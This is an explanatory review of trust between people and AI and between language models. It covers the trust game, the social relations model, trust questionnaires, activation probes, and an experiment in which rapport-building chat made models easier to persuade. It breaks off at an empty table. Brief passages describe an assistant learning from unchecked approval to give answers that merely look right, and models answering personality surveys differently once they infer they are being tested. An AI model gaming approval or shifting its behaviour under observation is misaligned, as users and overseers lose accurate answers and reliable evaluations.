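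These results concern checks in which one model redoes or judges another's work. If the purchasing agent can look up the supplier's stock record instead, it doesn't matter much whether the purchasing and selling agents share blind spots, though the check can be no more reliable than the record.

### The trust game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, introduced the trust game as an investment experiment. Two anonymous players start with $10 each. The sender passes on a whole number of dollars *s*, from nothing to all ten, and the experimenter triples it. The receiver then returns any amount *r*, from nothing to the whole 3s. They finish with:

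- sender: 10 − s + r
- receiver: 10 + 3s − r

The players meet only once, which rules out reputation, contracts and the threat of punishment as reasons to send or return money.

Two purely selfish players would exchange no money, as working backwards from the receiver's choice shows. The receiver loses a dollar for every dollar returned, so the best choice is r = 0, whatever the sender did. A sender who foresees this expects to finish with 10 − s, which is highest at s = 0. This is the game's subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that neither player could gain by choosing differently at any stage. It leaves the players with $20 between them when they could have had $40, but in practice people usually send something.

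Now suppose that the receiver always returns a share *q* of the tripled sum. The sender finishes with

10 − s + 3qs = 10 + (3q − 1)s

Each extra dollar sent brings in more than a dollar only if *q* is more than a third. A sender who knew *q* and cared only about the expected payoff would therefore send everything if *q* were above a third and nothing if it were below.

Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, used a receiver of this type. A language model played ten rounds as sender, and the receiver was a program that returned a fixed 0%, 50% or 100%. At 50%, a transfer of 10 brings back 15. The model could learn the percentage from earlier rounds but could not influence it by changing how much it sent. The program is therefore a tool of unknown reliability, and the sender's problem is close to that of a trustor deciding whether to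 check.

A partner who responds is different. Suppose that the receiver returns 20% of the tripled sum after a transfer of 5, but 50% after a transfer of 10:

- after sending 5, the sender has 10 − 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 8
- after sending 10, the sender has 10 − 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 15

A cautious sender who tests the receiver by sending 5 loses 2, and may well conclude that the receiver is untrustworthy. A sender who risks all 10 gains 5 from the same receiver. If the share returned rises evenly between these two transfers, the sender breaks even by sending about 7.2.

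For a share *q*(*s*) that depends on the transfer, the gain from sending slightly more is

3q(s) − 1 + 3s × q′(s)

where q′(s) is the rate at which the returned share rises with the transfer. For a tool, this last term is zero. For a responding partner, it is the part of the return that the trustor's own trust brings about. A sender who estimates *q* from past rounds and treats it as a fixed trait will leave that part out.

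Trusting a partner more does not always bring a better response. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, an online summary of the original experiment, gives an average return of $7.17 on transfers of $5 and $10.20 on transfers of $10. Recipients therefore returned 48% of the tripled transfer when sent $5 but 34% when sent $10, and senders who risked half their money ended up with more on average than those who risked all of it. Only six people sent $5 and five sent $10, so the exact figures don't mean much.

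A receiver who returns more after a larger transfer may be responding to the money rather than the trust. Cox (2000), in *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity*, proposed two control games to separate these motives. In one, the receiver can't return anything, which isolates the sender's generosity. In the other, the receiver gets the same sums as in the trust game, but the sender makes no decision. Returns in this second game can't be a reward for being trusted, so only the amount by which returns in the trust game exceed them counts as reciprocity.

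In *Attributions of trust and the calculus of reciprocity*, Pillutla, Malhotra and Murnighan (2003) themselves varied the amount sent and told receivers whether the sender had started with $10 or $20. A $10 transfer could be everything the sender had or half of it, and a receiver who considered only the amount received would treat the two alike.

Repeated play gives even a selfish receiver a reason to return money. Suppose the sender sends 10 every round until the receiver keeps everything, and then never sends again. A receiver who returns a share *q* keeps 30(1 − q) each round. If another round always follows with probability δ, the receiver's expected total is 30(1 − q)/(1 − δ), compared with 30 from keeping everything once. Returning *q* is at least as good when δ is at least *q*. A 50% return therefore requires at least an even chance of another round. Since the sender needs more than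 a third back, this arrangement can't work if the chance is a third or less.

This works only if the end of the game is uncertain. If selfish players know which round is last, the receiver will keep everything in that round, which removes any reason to return money in the round before, and so on back to the start. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* that repeated games can have several equilibria, depending on what players believe about each other.

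This arrangement is a case of Hardin's encapsulated interest, and it works only if the sender remembers what happened. A purchasing agent with no past orders in its context can't punish a supplier for breaking a promise.

The checking model can also include the partner's response. Chu and Huang let some of the trustor's actions, such as helping a partner, improve the partner's later work, and they cite research suggesting that intrusive oversight can reduce effort. With the other numbers as before, a check that catches 60% of errors lowers the average cost from 2 to 1.8. But if the partner resents the check and the partner's reliability drops from 90% to 85%, the cost with checking is 1 + 0.4 × 0.15 × 20 = 2.2, and the trustor would have done better not to check.

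### Trust in a particular partner

A large transfer in the trust game may come from a sender who trusts everyone. It may also come from one who trusts this receiver in particular, or from one who met a receiver whom everyone trusts. Kenny (1998), in *Social Relations Modeling Information*, describes a model that separates these possibilities. He and Larry La Voie developed it in the late 1970s for people, but he notes that the parties can also be animals, organisations or countries. Applied to trust, the model is

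T(i, j) = m + a(i) + b(j) + g(i, j)

Here T(i, j) is how far *i* trusts *j*, and *m* is the general mean. The actor effect a(i) is *i*'s tendency to trust others, and the partner effect b(j) is *j*'s tendency to attract trust. The relationship effect g(i, j) is *i*'s trust in *j* beyond what the other terms predict.

The table below shows trust scores for four invented agents, with a general mean of 5. The number beside each agent's name is its actor effect in the rows and its partner effect in the columns. Each cell gives the trust score, followed by the relationship effect in brackets.

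| Trustor ↓ Trustee → | A: +1 | B: 0 | C: 0 | D: −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: −1 | – | 6 (+2) | 2 (−2) | 3 (0) |
| B: 0 | 6 (0) | – | 6 (+1) | 3 (−1) |
| C: +1 | 7 (0) | 5 (−1) | – | 6 (+1) |
| D: 0 | 6 (0) | 4 (−1) | 6 (+1) | – |

Two pairs of agents can have the same trust scores but differ in whether their special trust is mutual. Agents A and B give each other a 6. A is wary and would normally give B a 4, so its 6 includes special trust of +2. B gives A a 6 because everyone trusts A highly, so B has no special trust in A. C and D also give each other a 6, but each has special trust of +1 in the other.

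Kenny therefore distinguishes two kinds of reciprocity. Generalised reciprocity is the correlation between actor and partner effects, so it is positive if agents that trust others more also tend to be trusted more. In this table it is −0.5, mainly because A trusts others little but is trusted a lot. Dyadic reciprocity is the correlation between the two relationship effects in each pair. It is only 0.14 here, because C and D are an exception in returning each other's special trust.

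A researcher would have to estimate these effects from the scores. In a round-robin design, every agent rates every other, which gives scores in both directions. Row averages alone are slightly misleading because no agent rates itself. For example, A's average is 3.67 rather than 4 because A attracts the most trust and its average doesn't include a rating of itself. The estimates have to correct for this. The researcher also needs more than one measurement per pair to tell special trust from random error.

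Now suppose that A and B serve only as trustors, and C and D only as trustees. The researcher sees four scores: 2, 3, 6 and 3. With repeated measurements, these show that A trusts C less than one would expect from the other scores that A gives and C receives. They don't show whether C trusts A more or less than expected. That effect is 0 in the table, but it could be +3 or −3 without changing any of the four scores. Adding trustors, trustees or repetitions won't help, because the effect appears only in the scores that C gives.

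Surveys in which people rate chatbots have this one-sided design, as does the experiment by Buyl and colleagues. That experiment paired each model with a copy of itself, so all its pairs fall on the diagonal, which is empty in a table for people. A diagonal score is the sum of a model's actor effect, its partner effect and its special trust in its own copies, and these can't be separated. Swapping the roles would help only if the two copies had different prompts or histories. A round robin would need several different models, or one model with several sets of instructions that the researcher treats as separate agents.

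### Matching the model to the kind of trust

The checking model fits a trustee that would do the same work no matter how much the trustor trusted it. This is true of the woman's chatbot if it keeps no memory between conversations. It is also true of the design agent that has already finished its plan when the coding agent decides whether to check it. The same formula applies in both cases, even though the first trustor is a person and the second is an AI.

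The trust game fits a purchasing agent and a selling agent better, provided that the supplier treats customers differently depending on how much they commit. For example, it might reserve its best stock for buyers who place large orders without a penalty clause. Reciprocal behaviour of this kind, as in general, does not require the selling agent to have a stake.

The social relations model, or something like it, fits questions about mutual trust, including trust between people and AI systems. Each user could rate several assistants, and each assistant could make decisions that depend on trust in several users. The model's algebra allows this, although researchers would need some care to make the ratings and the decisions comparable.

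Even a person's trust in an AI has to be modeled with the responding version of the trust game when the AI adapts to its user. If an assistant remembers what users tell it, a user who trusts it with her medical history and lets it handle her appointments may get better help next month than a user who tries it only on trivial questions. The wary user will find the assistant mediocre, like the sender who risked only 5. A chatbot without memory also gives better answers to fuller questions, but it would give a wary user and a trusting user the same answer if they typed the same words. The adaptive assistant can give them different answers because of how far each trusted it before.

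Trust can also do harm when an assistant adapts to it. If a developer trains an assistant on its users' approval, and they approve answers without checking them, the assistant may learn to produce answers that look right. Suppose its reliability stays at 90% if users check but falls to 85% if they don't. A check costs 1 and catches 40% of errors, and each uncaught error costs 20. Under the original formula, which fixes reliability at 90%, checking isn't worthwhile because it saves only 0.8 on average. But when reliability depends on checking, not checking costs 0.15 × 20 = 3 on average, while checking costs 1 + 0.06 × 20 = 2.2, so checking is the better choice.

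## Questionnaires and internal measures of trust

The social relations model requires a score for how much each party trusts every other, and the simplest way to get one is with a questionnaire. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 journal articles that used questionnaires to measure people's trust in AI systems, including chatbots, robots and medical AI. The articles, all published before December 2023, varied widely in their definitions of trust and the questions they used.

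A researcher can give the same questionnaires to a language model and get an answer to every item, but it is much less clear what those answers measure. With an open model, the researcher can instead record the internal activity while the model processes a message and look for trust there.

### Scales for trust in machines

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000) introduced one of the most widely used trust scales. The researchers collected words that people connect with trust and distrust, studied which ones people considered similar, and turned the resulting groups into twelve items. Seven express trust, for example that the system is dependable or has integrity, and five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or that the respondent is wary of it.

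Jian and colleagues also asked about trust between people, trust in machines and trust in general, and found similar components for all three. This is some evidence against a deep difference between human trust in AI and trust between people, at least in how people use the word. But people could describe both in the same words and still trust a machine for different reasons than they trust a friend.

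They also concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, which would let researchers reverse the distrust items and average all twelve. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski et al., 2024) tested this in an experiment where 1,485 people watched interactions with a trustworthy or an untrustworthy AI, either a self-driving vehicle or a chatbot. The results suggest that trust and distrust are separate and can coexist. For example, the woman with the rash might find her chatbot dependable about skin conditions but be wary of what the company does with her photographs. A single average would put her near the middle of the scale and hide both attitudes.

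De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, argue that chatbots need a scale of their own because they converse in ways that closely resemble people. Their Trust-In-LLMs Index builds on the psychologist Daniel McAllister's distinction between cognitive trust, which comes from judging that someone is competent and reliable, and affective trust, which comes from an emotional bond. They surveyed 1,000 people in the United States, but used only the 521 who had ever used a large language model to develop the scale. Half of these served to find its structure and the other half to test it. Six of the original eight items survived, in two groups:

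- **Closeness:** feeling dismay if conversations with the model suddenly stopped; expecting a caring response to worries about one's wellbeing; investing a lot of time in improving one's prompts.
- **Reliance:** counting on the model not to make one's job harder through careless work; trusting its results overall but keeping the last word; trusting language models more than other people.

This two-factor structure fitted the second half of the sample well, with a comparative fit index of 0.995 (1 is a perfect fit). However, closeness and reliance correlated at 0.94, so they shared about 88% of their variance. Some statistical criteria favoured a single factor, and De Duro and colleagues chose two partly because McAllister's theory has two. These results are therefore weak evidence that people have a separate, emotional kind of trust in language models.

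Some items are also questionable measures of trust. People may spend a long time on their prompts because they expect careless answers. The item about the last word counts as a sign of trust, though someone who always keeps the last word withholds some trust. De Duro and colleagues suspect that respondents reacted mainly to that item's opening clause, which is about trusting the results overall.

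People who had used a language model averaged 14.55 on a scale from 6 to 30, while those who never had averaged 7.42. The gap partly reflects experience rather than trust, because the score counts time spent improving prompts, and people who have never written a prompt can hardly have spent any.

### Scales for trust in a partner

Larzelere and Huston's Dyadic Trust Scale has eight items about a particular partner, such as whether the partner is honest, is sincere about promises and treats the respondent fairly. It mostly measures perceived honesty and benevolence. It hardly measures ability, so a person could give a perfect score to a spouse who drives badly. A chatbot that is bad at medicine would not deserve a user's trust in its medical advice, however honest it was.

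*Trust in Close Relationships* (Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, 1985) divides trust into three components that depend less and less on what the partner has already done:

- **Predictability** is the belief that the partner behaves consistently.
- **Dependability** is a judgement about the partner's character, especially when something important is at stake.
- **Faith** is confidence about situations that the couple has never faced.

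Predictability applies fairly easily to machines. Dependability does too, if "character" can mean a stable tendency. Faith is harder to apply. Taddeo's artificial agents would have none, because they trust only based on a record.

The table takes five items, some of them paraphrased, and asks whether each makes sense for the two kinds of trust.

| Item | A person about a chatbot | A language model about another model |
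|---|---|---|
| The system is dependable (Jian and colleagues) | Yes, after enough use to judge | Only with evidence about that partner in its context |
| I would feel dismay if our interactions stopped (De Duro and colleagues) | Yes, though it measures attachment as much as trust | Doubtful, since it asks about a feeling the model may not have |
| I trust language models more than other people (De Duro and colleagues) | Yes, though it leaves open which people and which task | Not as worded, because "other people" assumes a human respondent |
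| My partner is mainly interested in their own welfare (Larzelere and Huston) | Hardly, unless the person thinks of the company behind the chatbot | Hardly, unless the question is about the partner's owner |
| My partner will support me whatever the future brings (Rempel and colleagues) | Partly, though the company may change or withdraw the chatbot | Not if the relationship ends with the session |

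The item about welfare shows how a poor fit can distort a score. Agreeing with it lowers the trust score, so a respondent who disagrees because they think a chatbot has no welfare appears trusting. Another respondent, who agrees because they are thinking of the company's profits, appears distrustful. The two may trust the chatbot equally but have interpreted the question differently.

Psychologists call a scale invariant across two groups if the same score means the same level of trust in both. Researchers would need a scale that is invariant across people and language models to tell whether people trust chatbots more or less than chatbots trust each other. A researcher could reword the welfare item to ask whether the partner puts its owner's interests ahead of giving an accurate answer, which would make sense for both the woman and the purchasing agent. But Larzelere and Huston validated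 their items on couples, so the new version would need its own validation.

### What people report about chatbots

Buyl and colleagues' argument implies that people treat AI systems as tools and do not expect to owe them anything. *Servant by default?* (Tschopp, Gieselmann and Sassenberg, 2023) provides some evidence on this. The researchers adapted a questionnaire about human relationships and gave it to regular users of voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, with 367 respondents in June 2021 and 362 in November 2022. On a scale from 1 to 7, the 2021 respondents gave average ratings of 4.74 to descriptions of a hierarchy, such as leader and follower, 4.29 to descriptions of an exchange, and 2.46 to descriptions of a bond between peers. The 2022 results were almost the same.

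The users saw their assistants more as servants than as friends, which fits the description of AI as a tool. The exchange score is more surprising. One of its items states that the user has a right to a fair return for what they put into the interaction, but this concerns only what the user expects from the assistant. An item about taking turns doing what the other wants belonged to the peer group, which scored low. These users seem to have expected something back without feeling that they owed the assistant much, roughly as Buyl and colleagues assume.

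Tschopp and colleagues also measured trust, using an adapted version of Jian and colleagues' scale. Trust correlated at 0.26 with seeing the relationship as an exchange, 0.12 with seeing it as a hierarchy, and 0.13 with seeing it as a bond between peers. All three correlations are weak. Both surveys also predate the wide use of chatbots built on large language models.

Pitts and Motamedi (2025), in *Understanding human-AI trust in education*, asked whether trust in such chatbots resembles trust in people or trust in ordinary software. They surveyed 229 undergraduates at the University of Florida in autumn 2024, with two sets of items. The items for human-like trust covered ability, benevolence and integrity, as in Mayer and colleagues' theory. Those for system-like trust covered functionality, helpfulness and reliability. Because chatbots converse, Pitts and Motamedi expected human-like trust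 to be the better predictor of all four outcomes they measured:

| Outcome | Effect of human-like trust | Effect of system-like trust |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to depend on the chatbot | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Enjoyment | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Perceived usefulness | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Intention to use it | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.71 |

The prediction held only for willingness to depend on the chatbot. One article that Aquilino and colleagues reviewed also found that trust in an AI's functioning had a greater total effect on the intention to use it than human-like trust did.

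Human-like and system-like trust correlated at 0.82, so these figures do not establish that two separate kinds of trust are at work, and it is hard to say precisely how much each contributes. Human-like trust on its own correlated at 0.64 with the intention to use the chatbot, but it added almost nothing once system-like trust was in the model.

Pitts and Motamedi interpret the overlap as a possible sign that trust in AI is a distinct form of trust. A simpler explanation is that the two sets of items partly measure the same thing, since a chatbot's "ability" is hard to distinguish from its "functionality". But the students did distinguish between some qualities, rating the chatbot's functionality 3.8 on average and its integrity only 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5.

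Surveys like these can't show what causes trust. For *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues had 115 people hold more than 2,000 exchanges with a chatbot that used Google's Gemini 2.0. For about half of the participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence. For the rest, the researchers varied its cognitive empathy (working out what the user thinks or feels) and its affective empathy (seeming to share the feeling). Participants rated their trust and other impressions from 1 to 7 after every two exchanges.

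Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points. Warmth raised it by 0.6 and cognitive empathy by 0.5, while affective empathy had no detectable effect. Warmth also raised the chatbot's apparent humanity by 1.3 points, so a chatbot can seem more human without becoming much more trusted. Competence did not significantly raise apparent humanity.

The size of the competence effect depends partly on how bad the chatbot was at the minimal level, and most of the gain came between minimal and medium. The effect of cognitive empathy may also be an effect of perceived competence, because the instructions for cognitive empathy raised ratings of the chatbot's competence by 0.8 points. Participants were mostly young adults, and Kadambi and colleagues told them they were dealing with an AI. Still, the results suggest that what people call trust in a chatbot is largely a judgement of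 its competence, which is close to the theories of Lee and See and of Taddeo.

A questionnaire score also depends on the person answering. In another article in Aquilino and colleagues' review, trust in AI correlated strongly with a general readiness to trust other people and institutions. In Kenny's terms, part of the score is an actor effect, so the chatbot doesn't account for all of it.

### Why a model's answers are weaker evidence

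People's answers are far from perfect evidence of their trust. Pitts and Motamedi acknowledge that the relation between students' reported trust and their actual trust in a chatbot over time remains unclear. But a person has an attitude before answering a questionnaire and usually still has it the next day. Giving questionnaires to language models raises several additional problems.

One is agreeableness. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Sühr and colleagues found that models often agreed with opposite statements, such as that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. Suppose a model likewise answers 6 out of 7 to all twelve of Jian and colleagues' items. Its trust items average 6, its reversed distrust items average 2, and its overall score is 4.3, which looks like moderate trust. If the researcher scores trust and distrust separately,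 as Scharowski and colleagues' results recommend, the same answers look like strong trust and strong distrust. Both interpretations are wrong if the model merely tends to agree.

The Trust-In-LLMs Index has no reverse-worded items to reveal a tendency to agree regardless of content. A model that answered 4 out of 5 on every item would score 24, far above the average score of human users, whatever it was rating.

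Answers also depend on how a researcher presents the questions. *Large Language Models Display Human-Like Social Desirability Biases in Big Five Personality Surveys* (Salecha et al., 2024) found that models gave more socially desirable answers when they could infer that they were taking a personality test. GPT-4's scores moved by 1.2 human standard deviations. People also try to look good in surveys, but a shift that large could easily hide the effect of a partner's behaviour. With trust, it isn't obvious which answer is desirable, because a model might have learned from its training that it should be friendly to a partner or careful with unverified claims.

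AI agents also lack a lasting state between sessions. A purchasing agent that rates a supplier's selling agent 6 today and 6 next week may be reacting to the same text twice, rather than maintaining its trust as a person might. Its rating could drop sharply because somebody left the order history out of its context. Asking about trust can also create the attitude the question is supposed to measure, because once a model has written that its partner is dependable, that answer becomes part of the context for whatever it does next.

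The most serious objection is that a model's answers may not predict its behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this for personality traits. Models described themselves in fairly stable and coherent ways, but these descriptions did not reliably predict their behaviour in tasks. Assigning a model a persona changed its answers as intended but had little or inconsistent effect on its behaviour. The study measured personality rather than trust, so it does not show whether answers to the dyadic trust questionnaire used by Buyl and colleagues predict behaviour. It does mean that a trust score needs to be checked against behaviour before anyone treats it as a measure of trust.

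De Duro and colleagues' work with GPT-4 illustrates another difficulty, about who the respondent is. Before surveying people, they used GPT-4 to produce 800 sets of answers to their questionnaire. They told it to impersonate Americans of various ages, incomes and levels of education, and specified how much each one trusted language models. One persona was a 22-year-old graduate who did not trust them at all.

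Some of GPT-4's answer patterns resembled those of the human sample, so the method may be useful for testing questionnaire items cheaply. But the answers describe the trust of invented people. The answers are also not independent in the way that 800 people's answers are, because GPT-4 wrote them in batches of five for each persona.

In GPT-4's answers, the item most strongly connected with the others was about trusting language models more than other people, while in the human answers it was about time spent on prompts. De Duro and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's result might reflect a bias towards other language models. A more obvious explanation is that they had assigned each persona a level of trust, and an item that mentions trust outright is the one most likely to reflect that level. The result also concerns only how strongly the items correlate, so it does not show that GPT-4 trusts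 other models more than people.

A questionnaire can still be useful for testing what changes a model's answers. An experimenter could give a purchasing agent a record showing that a supplier kept 46 of 50 promises, or 30 of 50, and keep everything else the same. If the agent's trust ratings are higher for the better record across different wordings, reversed items and item orders, they at least respond to evidence about the supplier. The ratings don't show whether the agent then checks the better supplier less often.

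### Looking for trust inside a model

In *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026) looked for the concept of trust in GPT-J-6B, a small open model. They first had GPT-4o write one-line stories about two software engineers, Katherine and Alice. For trust, 100 stories showed Katherine trusting Alice and 100 showed the opposite. They did the same for related concepts such as competence and willingness, and distinguished Katherine's attitude towards Alice from Alice's towards Katherine.

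They then ran every story through GPT-J-6B and recorded its activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. For each concept *c*, they subtracted the average for the negative stories from the average for the positive ones:

v(c) = mean activation, positive stories − mean activation, negative stories

The result is a direction in the model's internal space. To compare trust with another concept, they calculated the cosine similarity of the two directions:

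similarity = v(trust) · v(c) / (‖v(trust)‖ ‖v(c)‖)

The similarity is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Debnath and colleagues counted a similarity as notable if it was as high as the top fifth of similarities among general concepts such as happiness, jealousy and pride.

Debnath and colleagues took the concepts related to trust from five human theories and found that the model's direction for trust aligned best with Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, followed by Marsh's. These are the two of the five that come from research on artificial agents, but the match may not mean much, because it depends heavily on how the researchers turned each theory into a list of words. Their list for McAllister, for instance, includes competence and reliability but nothing about emotional bonds, which are half of his theory. Their list for Mayer and colleagues includes "risk",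 which is a condition for trust rather than something that resembles it.

A direction of this kind can show that a model distinguishes stories about trust from stories about distrust, and which other distinctions are similar, but not that the model trusts anyone. A reader can understand that Katherine trusts Alice without trusting either of them, and the method measures something like that understanding. Directions found in a small model using stories about two people may also differ from those in the much larger models that companies now use as agents.

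*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to trust between AI agents because it studies messages that one agent receives from another. It defines a trustworthy message by six qualities: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, lack of bias, clarity and good writing. Its dataset contains more than 20,000 messages, some sound and the rest each lacking exactly one of these qualities.

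Their method uses attention weights, which control how much each earlier piece of text (a token) contributes to what the model computes at the current point. A model has many attention "heads", each with its own weights. For a message of *n* tokens, He and colleagues took the weights α₁ to αₙ that a head gives to those tokens from the end of the input, and combined them into a geometric mean:

A = (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)^(1/n)

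They averaged this over the model's layers to get one number per head, or 32 numbers for Llama 3.1-8B. A simple statistical classifier for each quality then used these numbers to calculate the probability that the message lacked that quality. Some heads reacted more to particular flaws, such as irrelevance or poor writing.

He and colleagues found that the classifiers separated flawed messages from other messages more clearly than GPT-4o's ratings of the same qualities did. They describe this as a mismatch between a model's internal attention and its output. If they are right, this is another reason to doubt self-reports, because a model could detect a flaw internally and still rate the message highly.

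However, the comparison does not establish that. The attention weights came from Llama and the ratings from GPT-4o, so the mismatch is between two different models. He and colleagues had also trained the classifiers on labelled examples from the same collection, an advantage GPT-4o did not have. The factual errors came from one existing dataset, the biased messages from another, and most of the rest from GPT-4o, so a classifier may partly have learned to recognise where a message came from.

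Even a perfect classifier of this kind would measure whether a message is trustworthy rather than whether the receiving agent trusts it. For example, a purchasing agent's attention might reveal that a delivery promise contradicts itself while the agent still places the order. He and colleagues start from the premise that agents process unreliable messages much like any others. They therefore use a separate system that blocks a message if its score passes a threshold and records each sender's violations, much like the older reputation systems.

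To connect an internal measure with trust, a researcher would have to change the model's internal state and observe how the model behaves. For example, the researcher could find a direction in the model's activations from cases in which a purchasing agent accepts or checks its partner's promises, then strengthen that direction while the agent considers a new promise. If the agent checked that partner less often but still checked its own arithmetic as carefully as before, the direction would plausibly represent trust in the partner. If the agent became careless about everything, the direction would represent something else.

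## A questionnaire, an investment game and persuasion compared between language models

Researchers can test whether a model's stated trust predicts its behaviour by measuring both after the same conversation. Buyl and colleagues did this in July 2025 with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They tried to make one copy of a model trust another, then gave the first copy a questionnaire, offered it investments or tried to persuade it. Methods that raised trust on one measure often left another unchanged or lowered it. All three developers have since released stronger models, so the exact scores may not hold for current systems.

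### How the experiment worked

The researchers tried to build trust in three ways:

- Two copies of a model made small talk, with three messages from each. The trustee knew that it was acting in an experiment and had to build rapport. There were eight versions of its instructions, which recommended humour or compliments, for example, or gave no advice at all.
- The trustor's context contained one of six prewritten dialogues of the same length, including lines that the trustor had supposedly written. In three of them the parties had a history, as podcast partners, gaming friends, or therapist and client. In the other three they were getting to know each other.
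- The trustor had one of five system prompts. Four described a relationship with the partner, such as a long collaboration. The fifth only said that the trustor was talking to another language model. The researchers used each prompt both alone and with small talk.

This makes 24 set-ups. One of the questions was whether the moon has an atmosphere, and a full run with GPT-4o and small talk would go as follows:

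1. The researchers ask GPT-4o the question in an empty conversation, without a system prompt. Suppose it answers no.
2. They show the question and this answer to another copy of GPT-4o and tell it to act as a persuasive debater. It writes a message arguing that the moon does have an atmosphere.
3. They pick a friendly chat at random from 50 that two copies of GPT-4o produced earlier. It might be about digital art, and has nothing to do with the moon.
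4. They give the trustor this chat, followed by the message from step 2. The trustor writes a reply that considers the argument.
5. They ask the original question again. The run scores 1 if the trustor now says yes, because its answer has changed, and 0 if it still says no.

The control condition leaves out the chat. Every set-up uses the same argument, so a difference between set-ups can't come from a better argument.

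The other two measures are simpler. After the chat, the script or the system prompt, the trustor answers a question, and the researchers compare the answer with the one it gives in an empty conversation. An investment scores the share of the budget that the trustor hands over. A questionnaire answer *y* from 1 to 7 scores (y − 1)/6, so a neutral 4 scores 50%. (The preprint's appendix divides by 7 instead, but its control scores, such as 58.3%, are only possible with 6.)

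### The models before any trust-building

The preprint by Buyl and colleagues lists the control scores in groups of three without saying which score belongs to which model. The order is most likely GPT-4o, Gemini, DeepSeek, because the paper lists the models that way. This order also fits the results in the text, such as the finding that trust-building raised investments mainly for Gemini, which would then start with the lowest investments and so have the most room to rise.

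| Control score (%) | GPT-4o | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire: dependability | 50.0 | 58.3 | 50.0 |
| Questionnaire: faith | 50.0 | 50.0 | 61.1 |
| Questionnaire: predictability | 41.7 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| Investment, $10 | 79.2 | 58.3 | 75.0 |
| Investment, $1,000 | 79.2 | 41.7 | 65.0 |
| Investment, $100,000 | 70.8 | 33.3 | 75.0 |
| Answers changed, contested questions | 36.3 | 77.6 | 59.9 |
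| Answers changed, politicians | 23.3 | 60.9 | 32.0 |

The questionnaire is an 18-item version of Rempel's scale, with six items for each component. Half of the items are reversed, so a model that agreed with everything would score 50%. The models gave neutral answers to most of the dependability items. The exception was the item on whether the trustor had found the trustee thoroughly dependable. It scored high even in the control condition, where the two had never dealt with each other, so the answer there can't have been based on evidence about the trustee.

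The questionnaire's wording also causes problems. Buyl and colleagues turned statements about "my partner" into questions that the trustee could ask about itself. One reversed item combines the question "Am I not very predictable?" with a question about whether people can always be certain how the trustee will act. A model that judges the trustee to be unpredictable would answer yes to the first and no to the second, but it has to give a single number for both.

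The researchers wrote 12 investment prompts and used each with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. Some resemble the trust game, with a return of up to two or five times the amount sent. Others offer a loan at 10% interest or a choice between cooperating and defecting. No money changes hands, and the trustee never decides how much to return.

Several of these prompts measure something other than trust. One asks the trustor for a gift and another asks it to divide a sum. Both test generosity, like the games Cox used as controls. In another prompt, both parties can put money into a project that multiplies the total by five and pays each of them half. Every dollar invested returns $2.50 to the investor whatever the partner does, so a selfish trustor would invest everything even if it had no trust in its partner.

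The persuasion test used 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 1,225 pairs of public figures, including politicians, for which the model had to say who had made the more positive impact on humanity. The pairs cover every combination from a list of 50 people that includes Heinrich Himmler and Rosa Parks, so some should be easy. Even without trust-building, Gemini changed 78% of its answers to the contested questions after one message. Each model faced arguments written by a copy of itself, so Gemini may have been easier to persuade or may have argued better.

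### What trust-building changed

The next table shows how far each method moved the scores from the control condition, in percentage points. The figures are averages over the three models and all versions of each method, calculated from the scores Buyl and colleagues published for the 24 set-ups.

| Measure | Small talk | Prewritten dialogue | System prompt | System prompt and small talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
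| Dependability | −0.6 | +0.8 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Faith | +10.5 | +8.8 | +3.3 | +10.0 |
| Predictability | +4.9 | +4.3 | +1.5 | +3.8 |
| Investment, $10 | +7.0 | +9.0 | +11.1 | +8.3 |
| Investment, $1,000 | −2.9 | +4.5 | +10.0 | −0.2 |
| Investment, $100,000 | −1.4 | −2.6 | +7.8 | −5.3 |
| Contested questions | +17.1 | +13.0 | +11.9 | +21.0 |
| Politicians | +7.8 | +4.0 | +8.5 | +11.6 |

Small talk raised reported faith but not dependability. Buyl and colleagues describe the models as reporting high trust, which seems too strong, because average faith after small talk was about 64%, a little short of "mildly agree", and predictability was still slightly below neutral. The effect also varied between models. GPT-4o's faith rose a lot, Gemini's faith and predictability both rose, and DeepSeek barely changed its answers.

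Small talk contains no record of the trustee's performance, so it shouldn't have changed trust much. Buyl and colleagues similarly note that the trustor can't verify whether the trustee ever really helped it. Most of the increases in the table are therefore signs of misplaced trust.

Small talk raised investments only when the budget was $10. With larger budgets it lowered them slightly on average, and for DeepSeek the drop was significant. Buyl and colleagues conclude that rapport began to cause distrust. DeepSeek's lower investments may be reasonable, because a few minutes of pleasant chat followed by a request for $100,000 resembles a scam.

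Persuasion gave the clearest result. Every method significantly raised the share of changed answers, and small talk combined with a system prompt raised it most. If the purchasing agent in the bearings example behaved like these models, a selling agent could get it to accept a weak excuse for late delivery more often by chatting first.

### Whether the measures agree

Buyl and colleagues then tested whether a set-up that raises one measure also raises the others. For each measure, they ranked the 24 set-ups by how much each had raised the score, then calculated the correlation between the rankings for each pair of measures. A correlation of −1 means that the two rankings are in opposite order.

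| Measures compared | Rank correlations |
|---|---|
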